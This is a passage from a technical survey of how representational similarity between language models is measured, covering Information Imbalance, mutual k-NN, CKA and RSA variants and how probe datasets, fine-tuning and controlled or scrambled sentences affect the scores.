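Another study examined books in more detail. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, used sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels in OPUS Books. Their measure, Information Imbalance, takes each text's single nearest neighbour in one representation and finds its rank among the text's neighbours in the other. With *N* texts,

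$$\Delta(X\to Y)=\frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

where $r_i$ is that rank for text *i*. Unlike mutual k-NN, a lower value means more similarity. The value is near 0 if nearest neighbours in *X* are also nearest in *Y*, and near 1 if the two representations are unrelated. With 1,001 texts, an average rank of 50 gives 0.1. Mutual k-NN with *k* = 10 counts a neighbour at rank 11 as a complete miss, but Information Imbalance treats it as a near hit. It can also differ between the two directions.

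Acevedo and colleagues gave the same English sentences to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They compared layers at equal relative depths, averaging over the last 20 tokens they kept. The models' first layers were very similar. Similarity dipped slightly about a tenth of the way through the layers, then was high and equal in both directions until about halfway. In the second half, DeepSeek's nearest neighbours predicted Llama's much better than Llama's predicted DeepSeek's. A symmetric score such as mutual k-NN cannot show that difference.

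### English in one model, German in the other

Wolfram and Schein also gave English texts from the books to one model and their German translations to another, then checked whether a text and its translation had corresponding neighbours. The scores were lower than with a single language, and the diagonal of the heat map was weak. Middle layers were more similar to each other than to early or late layers. Wolfram and Schein had to narrow the colour scale to make the pattern visible.

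When two models process the same English text, their early-layer representations can be similar because the inputs share words, spelling and punctuation. Translating one model's input removes much of this overlap, so the remaining similarity is more likely to reflect content.

Acevedo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared translations within one model. In DeepSeek-V3, sentences and their translations were most similar in the central layers, and the curves for German, Italian, Spanish, French and Dutch were nearly the same. Qwen3-8B, a newer model than any in Wolfram and Schein's study, gave similar curves for 12 languages. When Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the translations so that they no longer matched the original sentences, the Information Imbalance rose to about 1 at every layer.

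They also compared Llama's representations of English text with DeepSeek's representations of Hungarian text. A central layer of Llama best matched DeepSeek layers about 45% to 80% of the way through the model, so the similarity formed a broad region rather than a narrow diagonal. The first layers matched poorly.

The English–German diagonal may be weak partly because the activations come from only the last token. For English and Italian in DeepSeek-V3, Acevedo and colleagues found that neighbour overlap peaked at about 0.1 with the last token alone and about 0.4 with the average of 20 tokens. They conclude that a sentence's meaning is spread over many tokens. The last-token grids alone don't show how strong the English–German diagonal would be with averaging.

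Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, offer an explanation for the peak in the middle layers. They assume that sentences have a hidden hierarchy whose abstract upper levels are the same across languages and whose lower levels, such as vocabulary, differ. To predict the next token, an ideal model would first infer the abstract content from the tokens it has received, then work back down the hierarchy to a word in a particular language. If successive layers carry out these steps, representations of translations should be most similar in the middle layers.

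To test this, the researchers generated pairs of artificial languages with the same upper rules but different lower ones, and trained small transformers on them. Similarity between translations peaked in the middle layers, even when each language had its own model. Similarity was also higher when the languages shared more levels of the hierarchy. OLMo-3-7B showed a similar curve for English and Polish. The theory accounts for the broad pattern in the English–German grids, but it doesn't identify what the middle layers have in common. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes the kind of linguistic processing that models share in their deeper layers as an open question.

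### Differences other than genre

Film reviews and encyclopedia paragraphs tend to differ in length and in how they end, as well as in genre. The endings matter especially when the last token represents the whole text. A web page may end with a line about Twitter, and a review with a mark out of ten. The sentences that Acevedo and colleagues took from novels consistently ended in punctuation, often a full stop or a full stop and a quotation mark. They removed the last two tokens of every sentence because these marks made representations similar for trivial reasons. Datasets can also contain different numbers of texts, which changes the chance level of mutual k-NN.

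Such properties may affect some layers more than others. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) studied three models' last-token activations for passages of up to 100 tokens. For each passage, they took the 1,000 nearest passages from a separate reference set and estimated the number of independent directions in which those neighbours varied. They tried to predict this number from 46 properties of the passage, including its length, grammar and word frequencies.

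The properties explained about a quarter of the variance in an early layer of each model and between 44% and 55% in a middle layer. Leaving out four surface properties (the number of sentences, the number of tokens, sentence length and token length) reduced accuracy most in the early layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the variance explained fell from 25% to 20% in the early layer and from 55% to 53% in the middle layer. A dataset with longer passages or sentences might therefore change neighbours more in early layers than in middle layers. This inference is indirect because the study did not measure whether different models have the same neighbours.

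To attribute a difference between corpora to genre, one would need to draw the same number of texts from each, cut them to the same length and remove their typical endings. One would also need several samples of each genre, because scores vary even between datasets of the same kind. Gabriel and colleagues wrote a second set of inputs with the same categories but entirely different content. At the final layer, the average correlation between the models' distances was almost the same for the two sets (0.64 and 0.65), but the share of inputs with the same single nearest neighbour in two models rose from 0.32 to 0.41. Some of that rise may be chance, because each set had only 160 inputs. Either way, a gap of that size between film reviews and Wikipedia paragraphs would not be enough to show an effect of genre.

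## Benchmark prompts and instruction-tuned models

Benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to test models. Unlike a web page or a novel, a benchmark prompt calls for an answer. Base models often continue such a prompt instead of answering it, whereas instruction-tuned models have been trained on examples of requests and good replies. A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same architecture and differ only because of the tuning. Comparing them therefore shows whether a probe dataset can reveal a known change.

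### Gemma-2-9B before and after tuning

Wolfram and Schein compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, again using mutual k-NN. The two versions have the same number of layers, so each layer can be compared with the matching layer in the other version. On OpenWebText, matching layers were highly similar at all depths. The later layers were much less similar on prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a request for an answer of more than 400 words.

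Comparing the two versions only on web text would not have revealed this difference. The evidence is two heat maps for one pair of models, without average scores or a significance test. The 24 models include three other base models with tuned versions, all from the Llama series, and the appendix also has IFEval grids for them, but Wolfram and Schein discuss only the Gemma pair. They note that the 2020 study by John Wu, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues also found that fine-tuning affects later layers more.

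### Why the later layers differ

Wolfram and Schein offer two explanations. Later layers may do the work that instruction tuning targets, while early layers handle tasks that both versions need, such as basic grammar and parsing the input. Alternatively, the developers may have trained only the later layers.

Under the second explanation, the first 20 layers and the initial token vectors kept their old parameters, so both versions would compute the same activations in those layers for any text. The first 20 cells on the diagonal would score 1, apart from rounding errors, on IFEval as well as on web text. A score clearly below 1 in any of these layers would rule this explanation out. Since both versions are open-weight, one could also compare their parameters directly. Even if only the later layers changed, that wouldn't explain why those layers still match on web text.

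A third possibility is that small changes build up from layer to layer, so the last layers could differ most even if tuning changed every layer equally. To test this, one could feed the base model's activations from layer 20 into layer 21 of the tuned model. If the activations in later layers still differed from the base model's, the parameters of those layers would be responsible.

Changes can appear mostly in later layers even when developers train every layer. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, to judge sentiment, translate and answer questions. To see how much each layer revealed about the answer, they applied the model's final output step to that layer's activations. Fine-tuning changed the results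 mostly in later layers. However, this method is better suited to later layers, because the output step is trained to work on the last layer's activations.

Li and colleagues also estimated which parts of each model mattered most for a task by removing key information from the input, such as the words in a review that express sentiment. The layers with the most important parts were generally not the ones that had changed most. A large change in the later layers of Gemma-2-9B therefore wouldn't show that those layers matter most for following instructions.

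### Changes that even targeted prompts can miss

The Gemma result suggests probing a tuned model with the kind of input its tuning targeted. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *PRISM*. They trained base models further, a step called mid-training, on about 27 billion tokens with a large share of mathematics, code and science. They then compared the models before and after mid-training, using linear CKA on activations averaged over tokens. The probe datasets were 200 texts each from Wikipedia, the web collection C4 and the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

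In IBM's Granite-3.3, the final layers before and after mid-training had a CKA of about 0.89 on Wikipedia and C4, but only 0.63 on GSM8K. In Nvidia's Nemotron-H, the final-layer scores were 0.93 on Wikipedia and 0.75 on GSM8K, and one late layer fell to 0.41 on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, with its lowest score on C4 (0.71, compared with 0.78 on GSM8K), so mathematics prompts were not always the most sensitive probe for training that emphasised mathematics. Runwal and colleagues suggest that the models' different pretraining data may explain this, but they couldn't check without access to that data.

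The next stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It left CKA above 0.998 at every layer for all three models and all three probe datasets, including the mathematics prompts. Yet on 200 problems from another mathematics benchmark, Llama's success rate rose from 43.1% to 64.6% and Nemotron-H's from 61.6% to 83.0%. One possible reason CKA did not reflect this improvement is that the researchers recorded activations on fixed texts, not on the models' own solutions.

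A model can represent its own replies differently from other text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) grouped activations from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B by eight quantities, such as how surprising the latest token was, and averaged each group. The tuned model started as a copy of the base model, so their coordinates still correspond and the directions of the averages can be compared. When both versions read web text, the averages at layer 21 pointed in similar directions for seven of the eight quantities, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74. When the tuned model read its own chat replies, the cosines with the base model's web-text averages were negative for all eight.

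That comparison changed the model, the format and the text together. G. and Lindsey also kept the tuned model and the chat format fixed and replaced only the tuned model's replies with those of a small Qwen model. The directions differed almost as much as before, so much of the effect came from whether the model had generated the text itself.

CKA would miss much of this change because it ignores rotation. For six of the eight quantities, the base and tuned models' averages at layer 21 had a CKA of at least 0.79, despite the negative cosines. The paper's main text gives lower values of 0.2 to 0.5, so it is unclear how much of the arrangement remained after tuning.

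### Traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found clear traces of fine-tuning on ordinary text, although Wolfram and Schein's result might suggest that it leaves little trace there. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as documents with false advice about baking cakes, or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts, subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other, and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens.

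These averages carried information about the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers translated them into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning material, depending on the type of fine-tuning and the model. Adding the average difference to the cake model's activations while it answered a request for a joke made it write about baking instead. A GPT-5 agent that received these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

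Both results can hold because the two methods measure different things. Let $x_i$ be the original model's activation for text *i*, and $y_i$ the fine-tuned model's. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a vector *b* to every activation, plus a change $e_i$ that varies from text to text and averages zero:

$$y_i=x_i+b+e_i,\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i)=b$$

Averaging the differences cancels the changes specific to each text and leaves *b*. CKA starts by subtracting each model's average activation, which removes *b*:

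$$y_i-\bar y=(x_i-\bar x)+e_i$$

If every $e_i$ is zero, CKA is exactly 1, however large $b$ is. Mutual k-NN with straight-line distances would also be 1, because the shift doesn't change the distances between texts. Wolfram and Schein used cosine distance, which measures angles from the origin, so a shift can change some neighbours. If $b$ is small compared with the differences between texts, most neighbours will stay the same. Minder and colleagues did not calculate CKA or mutual k-NN for their models, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

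The kind of training matters too. Minder and colleagues argue that when all the fine-tuning documents share a subject, a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. Removing the resulting shift in representations from three models made their predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents. In two of them, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, which suggests that the models had overfitted to the documents.

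Instruction tuning covers many subjects, so it is less likely to shift a model's representations in the same way on every input. Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions and found no clear trace of the tuning, apart from a few possibly relevant words at one token position in one model. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed most of the trace. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grades never exceeded 2 out of 5.

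High similarity on ordinary text doesn't show that fine-tuning changed little, because the change may appear only on other inputs or may be a constant shift that the measure ignores. Averaging the activation differences between a model and its fine-tuned copy is a way to check for such a shift with little compute.

### Reasoning and programming prompts

Before Wolfram and Schein's study, researchers had noticed that results differed between benchmarks. In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) compared the final token's last-layer activations in 11 base models with about 7 billion parameters each. The inputs came from Winogrande, in which a model fills a blank in a sentence using common sense, and HumanEval, whose prompts describe code to write.

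The pattern of similarity across models changed considerably between Winogrande and HumanEval. By Procrustes distance, the older model GPT-J was about as similar to the other models as they were to each other on Winogrande, but it stood out as dissimilar on HumanEval. Falcon and StableLM Alpha stood out on Winogrande instead. The average rank correlation between the scores on the two benchmarks was only 0.34. Klabunde and colleagues expected some difference because the models had seen different amounts of code in training. But changing the measure mattered about as much as changing the dataset, since the average correlation between different measures on Winogrande alone was 0.35.

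Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether similarity scores also vary within a benchmark. They used 16 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, including the two largest only to check the results at large scale. The probe dataset contained 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (science questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a situation continues). They recorded each model's representation of the last token of each prompt and averaged linear CKA over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

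The models' representations were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Overlap among the five nearest neighbours was also higher on the hard problems (0.645) than on the easy ones (0.584). Four base models also had a higher CKA on problems that none of them solved (0.962) than on problems that all of them solved (0.827), so instruction tuning cannot be the only cause of the difference.

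The pattern did not hold for every benchmark:

| Benchmark | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy problems |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | −0.122 |

Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They proposed this after seeing the result and say that it needs independent testing. The overall gap between the hard and easy groups could also reflect differences between benchmarks as well as difficulty, because the groups may contain different shares of the four benchmarks.

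They also claim more broadly that models agree in their representations but disagree in their reasoning. They split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. All the activations also come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the scores do not directly compare the models' written reasoning.

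They also trained a classifier to predict one model's correctness from its activations, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the activation directions that predicted correctness changed 1.5% of answers in a test limited to the five problems that all 14 models solved, and 5.5% in a larger test. This suggests that the shared information has little influence on the answers, but there was little of it to begin with.

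The high scores are harder to interpret because, in a separate comparison on all 800 problems, untrained models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Usama and Chang attribute the untrained models' high average to their shared architecture. Similarities among the prompts may also contribute, as similarities among the input images did for the random image classifiers that Cui and colleagues studied.

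### Shared templates and small benchmarks

Benchmark prompts often share a template, such as a question followed by four lettered options and the word "Answer:". If every prompt ends with the same token, the last-token vectors are identical before the first layer. Subtracting their average leaves only zeros, and CKA becomes zero divided by zero. This may explain why Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.000 at this stage, although they attribute it to the models' different vocabularies.

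In later layers, the final token's activation depends on the rest of the prompt, so activations differ between prompts again. A shared ending can then lower similarity by removing an easy feature that models represent in similar ways, like the line about Twitter in the web texts. Combining benchmarks with different templates can raise CKA, because the similarity may come mainly from models separating the prompts by benchmark. The template then has the same effect as topic in the encyclopedia example.

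For multiple-choice questions, late layers might also group prompts by the letter the model is about to give. Suppose two models divide 2,048 questions into the same four equal groups but arrange the questions within each group in unrelated ways. With *k* = 10, the expected mutual k-NN score is 10/511, or about 0.02. This is four times the usual chance level but still low, so grouping questions by the same letters would not be enough to produce a high score.

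In their appendix, Wolfram and Schein include heat maps for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, but they do not describe the patterns or test them for diagonal structure.

Many benchmarks are also small. IFEval has 541 prompts and HumanEval has 164 problems, so with *k* = 10 the chance level of mutual k-NN is about 0.019 on IFEval and 0.061 on HumanEval. A score of 0.1 would be about twenty times chance on 2,048 web texts, but less than twice chance on HumanEval. Benchmark size can't explain the result for Gemma-2-9B, because fewer prompts raise the chance level equally at every layer, whereas similarity fell only in the later ones.

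Small samples also make differences harder to detect. When Usama and Chang used 50 problems per benchmark instead of 200, the gap between hard and easy problems on TruthfulQA was no longer statistically significant.

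## Controlled sentences that vary one property at a time

Real collections of text differ in many ways, so researchers can instead use sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president". Wu and Khosla used sentences like these to find out which properties of a text affect how much models agree.

Wu and Khosla compared 16 models. Eight are encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which read a sentence in both directions and mostly learned by filling in missing words. The other eight predict the next token. They include two versions of GPT-2 and six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Wu and Khosla applied RSA to mean-pooled activations from the second-to-last layer and averaged the scores over pairs of models.

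The 16 models form 120 pairs, and 64 of these combine an encoder with a next-token predictor, so more than half of an average over all pairs reflects agreement between two quite different kinds of model. The encoders and GPT-2 are also years older than current models, and all 16 are much smaller than the largest models, so the results may not apply to newer or larger ones.

### Near and distant sentences

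Wu and Khosla first asked whether different models' representations match as well for nearby sentences as for distant ones. They couldn't test this by comparing a mutual k-NN score with an RSA score, because the two measures have different scales. They therefore developed neighbourhood-weighted RSA, which keeps the scale of RSA and changes only how much each pair of sentences counts.

One starts by ranking all pairs of sentences by distance, separately in each model. Each pair then gets a weight $W_{ij}$. In the simpler version, the weight is 1 if either sentence is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models, and 0 otherwise. Finally, one correlates the two lists of ranks, counting each pair according to its weight:

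$$\text{NW-RSA}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,(u_{ij}-\bar u)(v_{ij}-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}(v_{ij}-\bar v)^2}}$$

Here $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ are a pair's ranks in the two models, and $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the weighted averages of those ranks. If *k* is large enough to include every sentence, all the weights are 1 and the score is ordinary RSA.

An invented example with four texts shows how the result can differ from both RSA and mutual k-NN:

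| Pair of texts | Rank in first model | Rank in second model | Weight when *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Ordinary RSA between the two models is 0.83. Every text has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so mutual k-NN is 1. Yet neighbourhood-weighted RSA is −1, because the closer of the two close pairs in one model is the farther apart in the other. A low score in small neighbourhoods therefore doesn't show that texts have different neighbours in the two models.

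Wu and Khosla applied the method to 10,000 sentences each from the web collections DCLM and FineWeb. The score was about 0.10 for the smallest neighbourhoods (the nearest 0.5% of sentences) and about 0.31 for the nearest 20%. Ordinary RSA gave about 0.53. The models' representations matched much better in the broad layout of the sentences than in the order of the short distances. This comparison is within one set of models at a time, so it doesn't conflict with Gröger and colleagues' finding that, after calibration, agreement about neighbours is what grows with model capability.

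Part of the gap comes from the rule for choosing pairs. Suppose two models are unrelated and the sentences are spread evenly in each. In small neighbourhoods, about half of the pairs that count are close in the first model and at a random distance in the second, and the other half are the reverse. If the ranks run from 0 to 1, the average rank in each model is 1/4, the average squared rank is 1/6 and the average product of the two ranks is about 0. The expected correlation is then

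$$\frac{0-\frac14\cdot\frac14}{\frac16-\frac1{16}}=-0.6$$

A score of 0.10 is therefore well above chance, and the score would rise with the size of the neighbourhood even for unrelated models. Wu and Khosla's other weighting scheme avoids this problem because its weights shrink smoothly with distance and are the product of one factor from each model, so unrelated models would score about 0. This scheme produced the same pattern, which makes it more likely that the gap is real. Even so, nearby pairs cover a narrow range of distances, which often lowers a correlation.

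Agreement was lower than on web text for a control set of 2,000 short sentences, nearly all six words long, from a study of the brain's language network. Half are ordinary sentences from varied sources. The rest were chosen to produce unusually strong or weak brain responses, and those chosen for strong responses are often ungrammatical. Agreement was also lower than on web text when Wu and Khosla kept only the ordinary half, so the unusual sentences can't fully explain the difference.

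In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) measured agreement between language models on single six-word sentences. They rotated the models' activations into shared coordinates, then checked how closely the vectors for each sentence pointed in the same direction. Plain descriptions of everyday actions scored highest, while technical statements, fragments and search-engine text scored lowest. The probability of a sentence's wording was the best predictor of agreement, but the correlation was only 0.19 after controlling for other properties. Predictability alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between web text and short sentences. Length may also contribute. If models represent sentence length in similar ways, this can raise their agreement on web text, where length varies, but has little effect when every sentence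 has six words.

### Sentences that share one property

If models agreed only about broad differences of subject, they should agree less on sentences about the same subject. Wu and Khosla tested this using groups of sentences that share one property, which they call linguistic equivalence classes. For each of five properties, they had 150 groups, each with one anchor sentence and 50 others that share the property with it. They calculated RSA on the 50 sentences in each group and averaged over the groups. For comparison, they calculated RSA on the 150 anchors, which don't share the property.

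| Class | What stays the same | What changes | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The task or correct response | Phrasing | 0.52 |
| Semantic | Meaning | Wording and grammar | 0.50 |
| Discourse | Surrounding context | The sentence within it | 0.46 |
| Entity | The relation described | The people or things involved | 0.44 |
| Syntactic | Grammatical form | Content words and meaning | 0.33 |
| Anchors only | Nothing in particular | All of these | 0.48 |

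The 0.50 for the semantic class is the clearest evidence that models agree about more than subject matter. All 50 sentences in each group of this class express the same proposition, but the models still agree about which are closer together. They may be agreeing about fairly superficial properties, such as length or use of the passive voice.

Agreement was lowest in the syntactic class, whose sentences differ in vocabulary and meaning, as the anchors do, but share a grammatical form. This suggests that models agree on ordinary sentences partly because those sentences differ in form. The syntactic class scored lowest at every depth, and also when Wu and Khosla replaced RSA with Procrustes or linear predictivity. The order of the other classes varied more. Under Procrustes and linear predictivity, the discourse class scored well below the anchors, but the entity class did not.

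A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote these sentences, which adds some uncertainty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and ordinary code checked them. The process discarded at least 29,780 sentences, more than half of them from the syntactic class, where sentences could not reuse any content word from the anchor. The final sentences in that class may therefore be less natural than the others. In other classes, both of the models being compared could pick up recurring patterns in the generator's writing. For example, the rules for the semantic, task and discourse classes allowed up to eight of the 50 sentences in a group to begin with the same three words. Wu and Khosla inspected ten examples of each class by hand and found no violations.

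### When the two models read different versions

High agreement between two models on ordinary sentences doesn't show which properties of the sentences the agreement depends on. In counterfactual RSA, Wu and Khosla's second method, one model reads the original sentences and the other reads both the originals and altered versions. If the alteration changes something that both models represent in similar ways, the agreement should fall.

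Let *A* and *B* be the two models and *g* the alteration, so that $g(x_j)$ is the altered version of sentence $x_j$. For *A*, one takes the ordinary distances between original sentences. For *B*, one takes the distance from each original sentence to the altered version of every other sentence:

$$D^{B,g}_{ij}=d\big(f_B(x_i),\,f_B(g(x_j))\big),\qquad \text{CF-RSA}=\rho_S\big(D^A_{ij},\,D^{B,g}_{ij}\big)\ \text{over all } i\neq j$$

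The distance between a sentence and its own altered version is not used, because the matching distance in *A* would be between a sentence and itself, which is always zero.

One of Wu and Khosla's pairs consists of "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". Compare both with two sentences about a turtle, using invented distances. Suppose that a difference in topic adds 0.6 to the distance between two sentences, and that a difference in polarity (one sentence is negative and the other is not) adds 0.2:

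| Turtle sentence | *A*: distance to "Nobody is riding…" | *B*: distance to "Nobody is riding…" | *B*: distance to "A person is riding…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The turtle isn't following the fish | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The turtle is following the fish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both models place the negative turtle sentence closer with the original sentence, but *B* places the affirmative one closer with the altered sentence, which is the opposite of *A*'s order. Over a whole dataset, such reversals lower the correlation. The correlation wouldn't fall if *A* ignored polarity, because *A* would then place both turtle sentences at the same distance and neither order in *B* would match it better. In this simple case, a lower correlation therefore means that polarity affects distances in both models.

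The fall in the score also depends on the mix of original sentences. If all the originals were affirmative and all the altered versions negative, every distance in *B* would grow by 0.2. The ranks, and therefore the score, would stay the same even though both models represent polarity.

Wu and Khosla took sentence pairs from existing benchmarks, 750 for each of four kinds of change. Changes of polarity, which they call logical scope, lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18. Rearranging an embedded clause, swapping who did what to whom, and reversing the order of two sentences hardly affected it. Procrustes and linear predictivity gave the same result. For those two measures, Wu and Khosla fitted the map between the models on original sentences and kept it fixed for the altered ones.

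#### Why swapping roles has so little effect

The small effect of swapping roles agrees with earlier results on single models. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a version that swapped the roles ("The author saved the lawyer") and a passive version with the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer"). The swapped version was closer to the original in the representations of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, but the 117 people who rated the sentences judged the passive version to be more similar. Most of the analysis used a single token's activation, but averaging over tokens gave the same pattern.

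Swapping roles thus moves a sentence only slightly, and its distances to hundreds of unrelated sentences stay nearly the same, so counterfactual RSA can't fall much whether or not the two models represent roles in similar ways. RSA on activations may also miss some information about roles that is held elsewhere in the model. Denning and colleagues found little of this information in the activations, but in BERT they could read it from some attention heads, the components that control how much each token draws on the others. Both sets of results fit Wu and Khosla's conclusion that agreement on these sentences comes largely from shared words.

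#### Negation or a negative word

The polarity result is harder to interpret because the change usually adds or removes a word, which directly changes the average over tokens. Swapping roles mostly keeps the same words, so it changes the average only through the effect of context. The polarity pairs come from SICK, a dataset of simplified image and video descriptions. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) describe in *SemEval-2014 Task 1* how its contradictions were made. For instance, "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" became "A sea turtle is not hunting for fish". One team in their competition found that checking for negative words identified 86.4% of the contradictions.

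Wu and Khosla argue that the effect goes beyond the words, because it is smallest in the first layer and grows through the middle ones. This is reasonable evidence, but the effect could also grow because later layers give more weight to the presence of a negative word without identifying what it applies to. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that early and middle layers move information about "not" to the word it negates, and suggests that the activation for a negated word may be roughly the sum of one part for "not" and one for the word. A shared "not" component would produce the reversals in the turtle example. But the study also finds that models construct a representation of the negated meaning, and that simple addition can't explain how they process negation.

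SICK could separate these explanations. Many of its source sentences have both a contradiction and a version that rearranges most of the same words, such as "A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea". Applying counterfactual RSA to both versions of the same sentences would remove the differences between benchmarks. Adding a word that doesn't reverse the meaning, such as "also", would show how much of the fall comes simply from adding a word.

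### Paraphrased and scrambled sentences

In another experiment, one model read 750 generated sentences of 18 to 35 words, and the other read either the same sentences or altered versions. RSA was 0.47 when both models read the same sentences. Paraphrasing lowered it to 0.44. Putting the words in random order and removing the punctuation lowered it to 0.22. Shuffled lists of only the content words and negations gave 0.21.

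Shared words therefore can't account for all the agreement between models, though they account for most of it in the first layer. In that layer, scrambled sentences agreed with the originals nearly as well as the originals did with each other, and better than paraphrases did. This result is likely when representations are averaged over tokens. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) points out that "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" have the same average if each word has a fixed vector. Word order affects the average only when the vectors depend on position or context. Within the early layers, paraphrases came to agree with the originals better than scrambled sentences did.

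Scrambling may have lowered similarity to 0.22 without destroying the information the models share. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) compared language models with image models after altering the captions of 1,000 photographs. When predicting language-model activations from image-model activations, scrambling the captions reduced accuracy more than deleting everything except nouns and verbs. Neither change reduced accuracy in the other direction. The activations for scrambled captions still contained as much information about the photographs, but they also varied in ways that couldn't be predicted from the photographs. Scrambling may have a similar effect in Wu and Khosla's experiment, because each sentence gets its own random order and only one of the two models reads the scrambled version.

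The scores of 0.18 for changed polarity and 0.22 for scrambling don't show that changing polarity disrupts agreement more, because the unaltered sentences also scored lower in the polarity experiment (0.43) than in the scrambling experiment (0.47). Baselines ranged from 0.43 to about 0.53 on web text, and Wu and Khosla caution against comparing absolute scores between experiments. The drop from baseline within each experiment is more informative, though it also depends on the original sentences. Wu and Khosla also gave both models the same word lists and nonsense words, and agreement fell but did not disappear.

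### Comparing the changes themselves

When most of the distance between sentences comes from vocabulary, a measure based on these distances can miss that two models represent a small grammatical change similarly. In *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) used pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "The dog barks" and "The dog bark". For each pair, they subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's activation near the end of the sentence from the grammatical one's, which removed most of the effect of vocabulary. They applied mutual k-NN to these differences, so two models score as similar if the sentence pairs that produce similar changes in one model also do so in the other.

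Zhou and colleagues compared 104 models on English, Chinese and Russian pairs. They set *k* to 1% of the number of pairs in each sample, which makes the chance level about 0.01. The average scores were 0.471 for English, 0.414 for Chinese and 0.139 for Russian. Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher agreement in English to its larger share of the training data.

The high scores may only show that models group the pairs by grammatical phenomenon, such as agreement between subject and verb. Each sample contained about 100 pairs per phenomenon. If two models grouped the pairs perfectly but arranged each group in unrelated ways, the expected score would be *k*/99:

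| Language | Phenomena | *k* | Expected score from grouping alone | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67 | 67 | 0.68 | 0.471 |
| Chinese | 38 | 38 | 0.38 | 0.414 |
| Russian | 45 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.139 |

Grouping alone could therefore produce the whole English score. It could also make the English score higher than the Chinese one, because *k* is larger relative to group size in English. But grouping doesn't explain the low Russian score, since *k* is larger in Russian than in Chinese. On the Russian pairs, the models either group the phenomena differently or hardly separate them.

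## Random strings, nonsense words and word lists

Controlled sentences still contain real words in a grammatical order. Researchers have also given both models the same meaningless input to find out how much the models' agreement depends on real words and grammar.

### Strings of random characters

Wolfram and Schein generated 2,048 strings, each made of 100 random letters, digits and punctuation marks. As before, they applied mutual k-NN to last-token activations from their 24 models. Strings still often had the same neighbours in layers of different models, but the diagonal structure disappeared. Early and late layers of one model were similar to both the early and the late layers of another, while the middle layers of different models were dissimilar.

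This result is a useful control for the web-text experiment. Vectors change gradually from layer to layer in every model, whatever the input. If this gradual change alone produced the diagonal on web text, random strings should produce one too.

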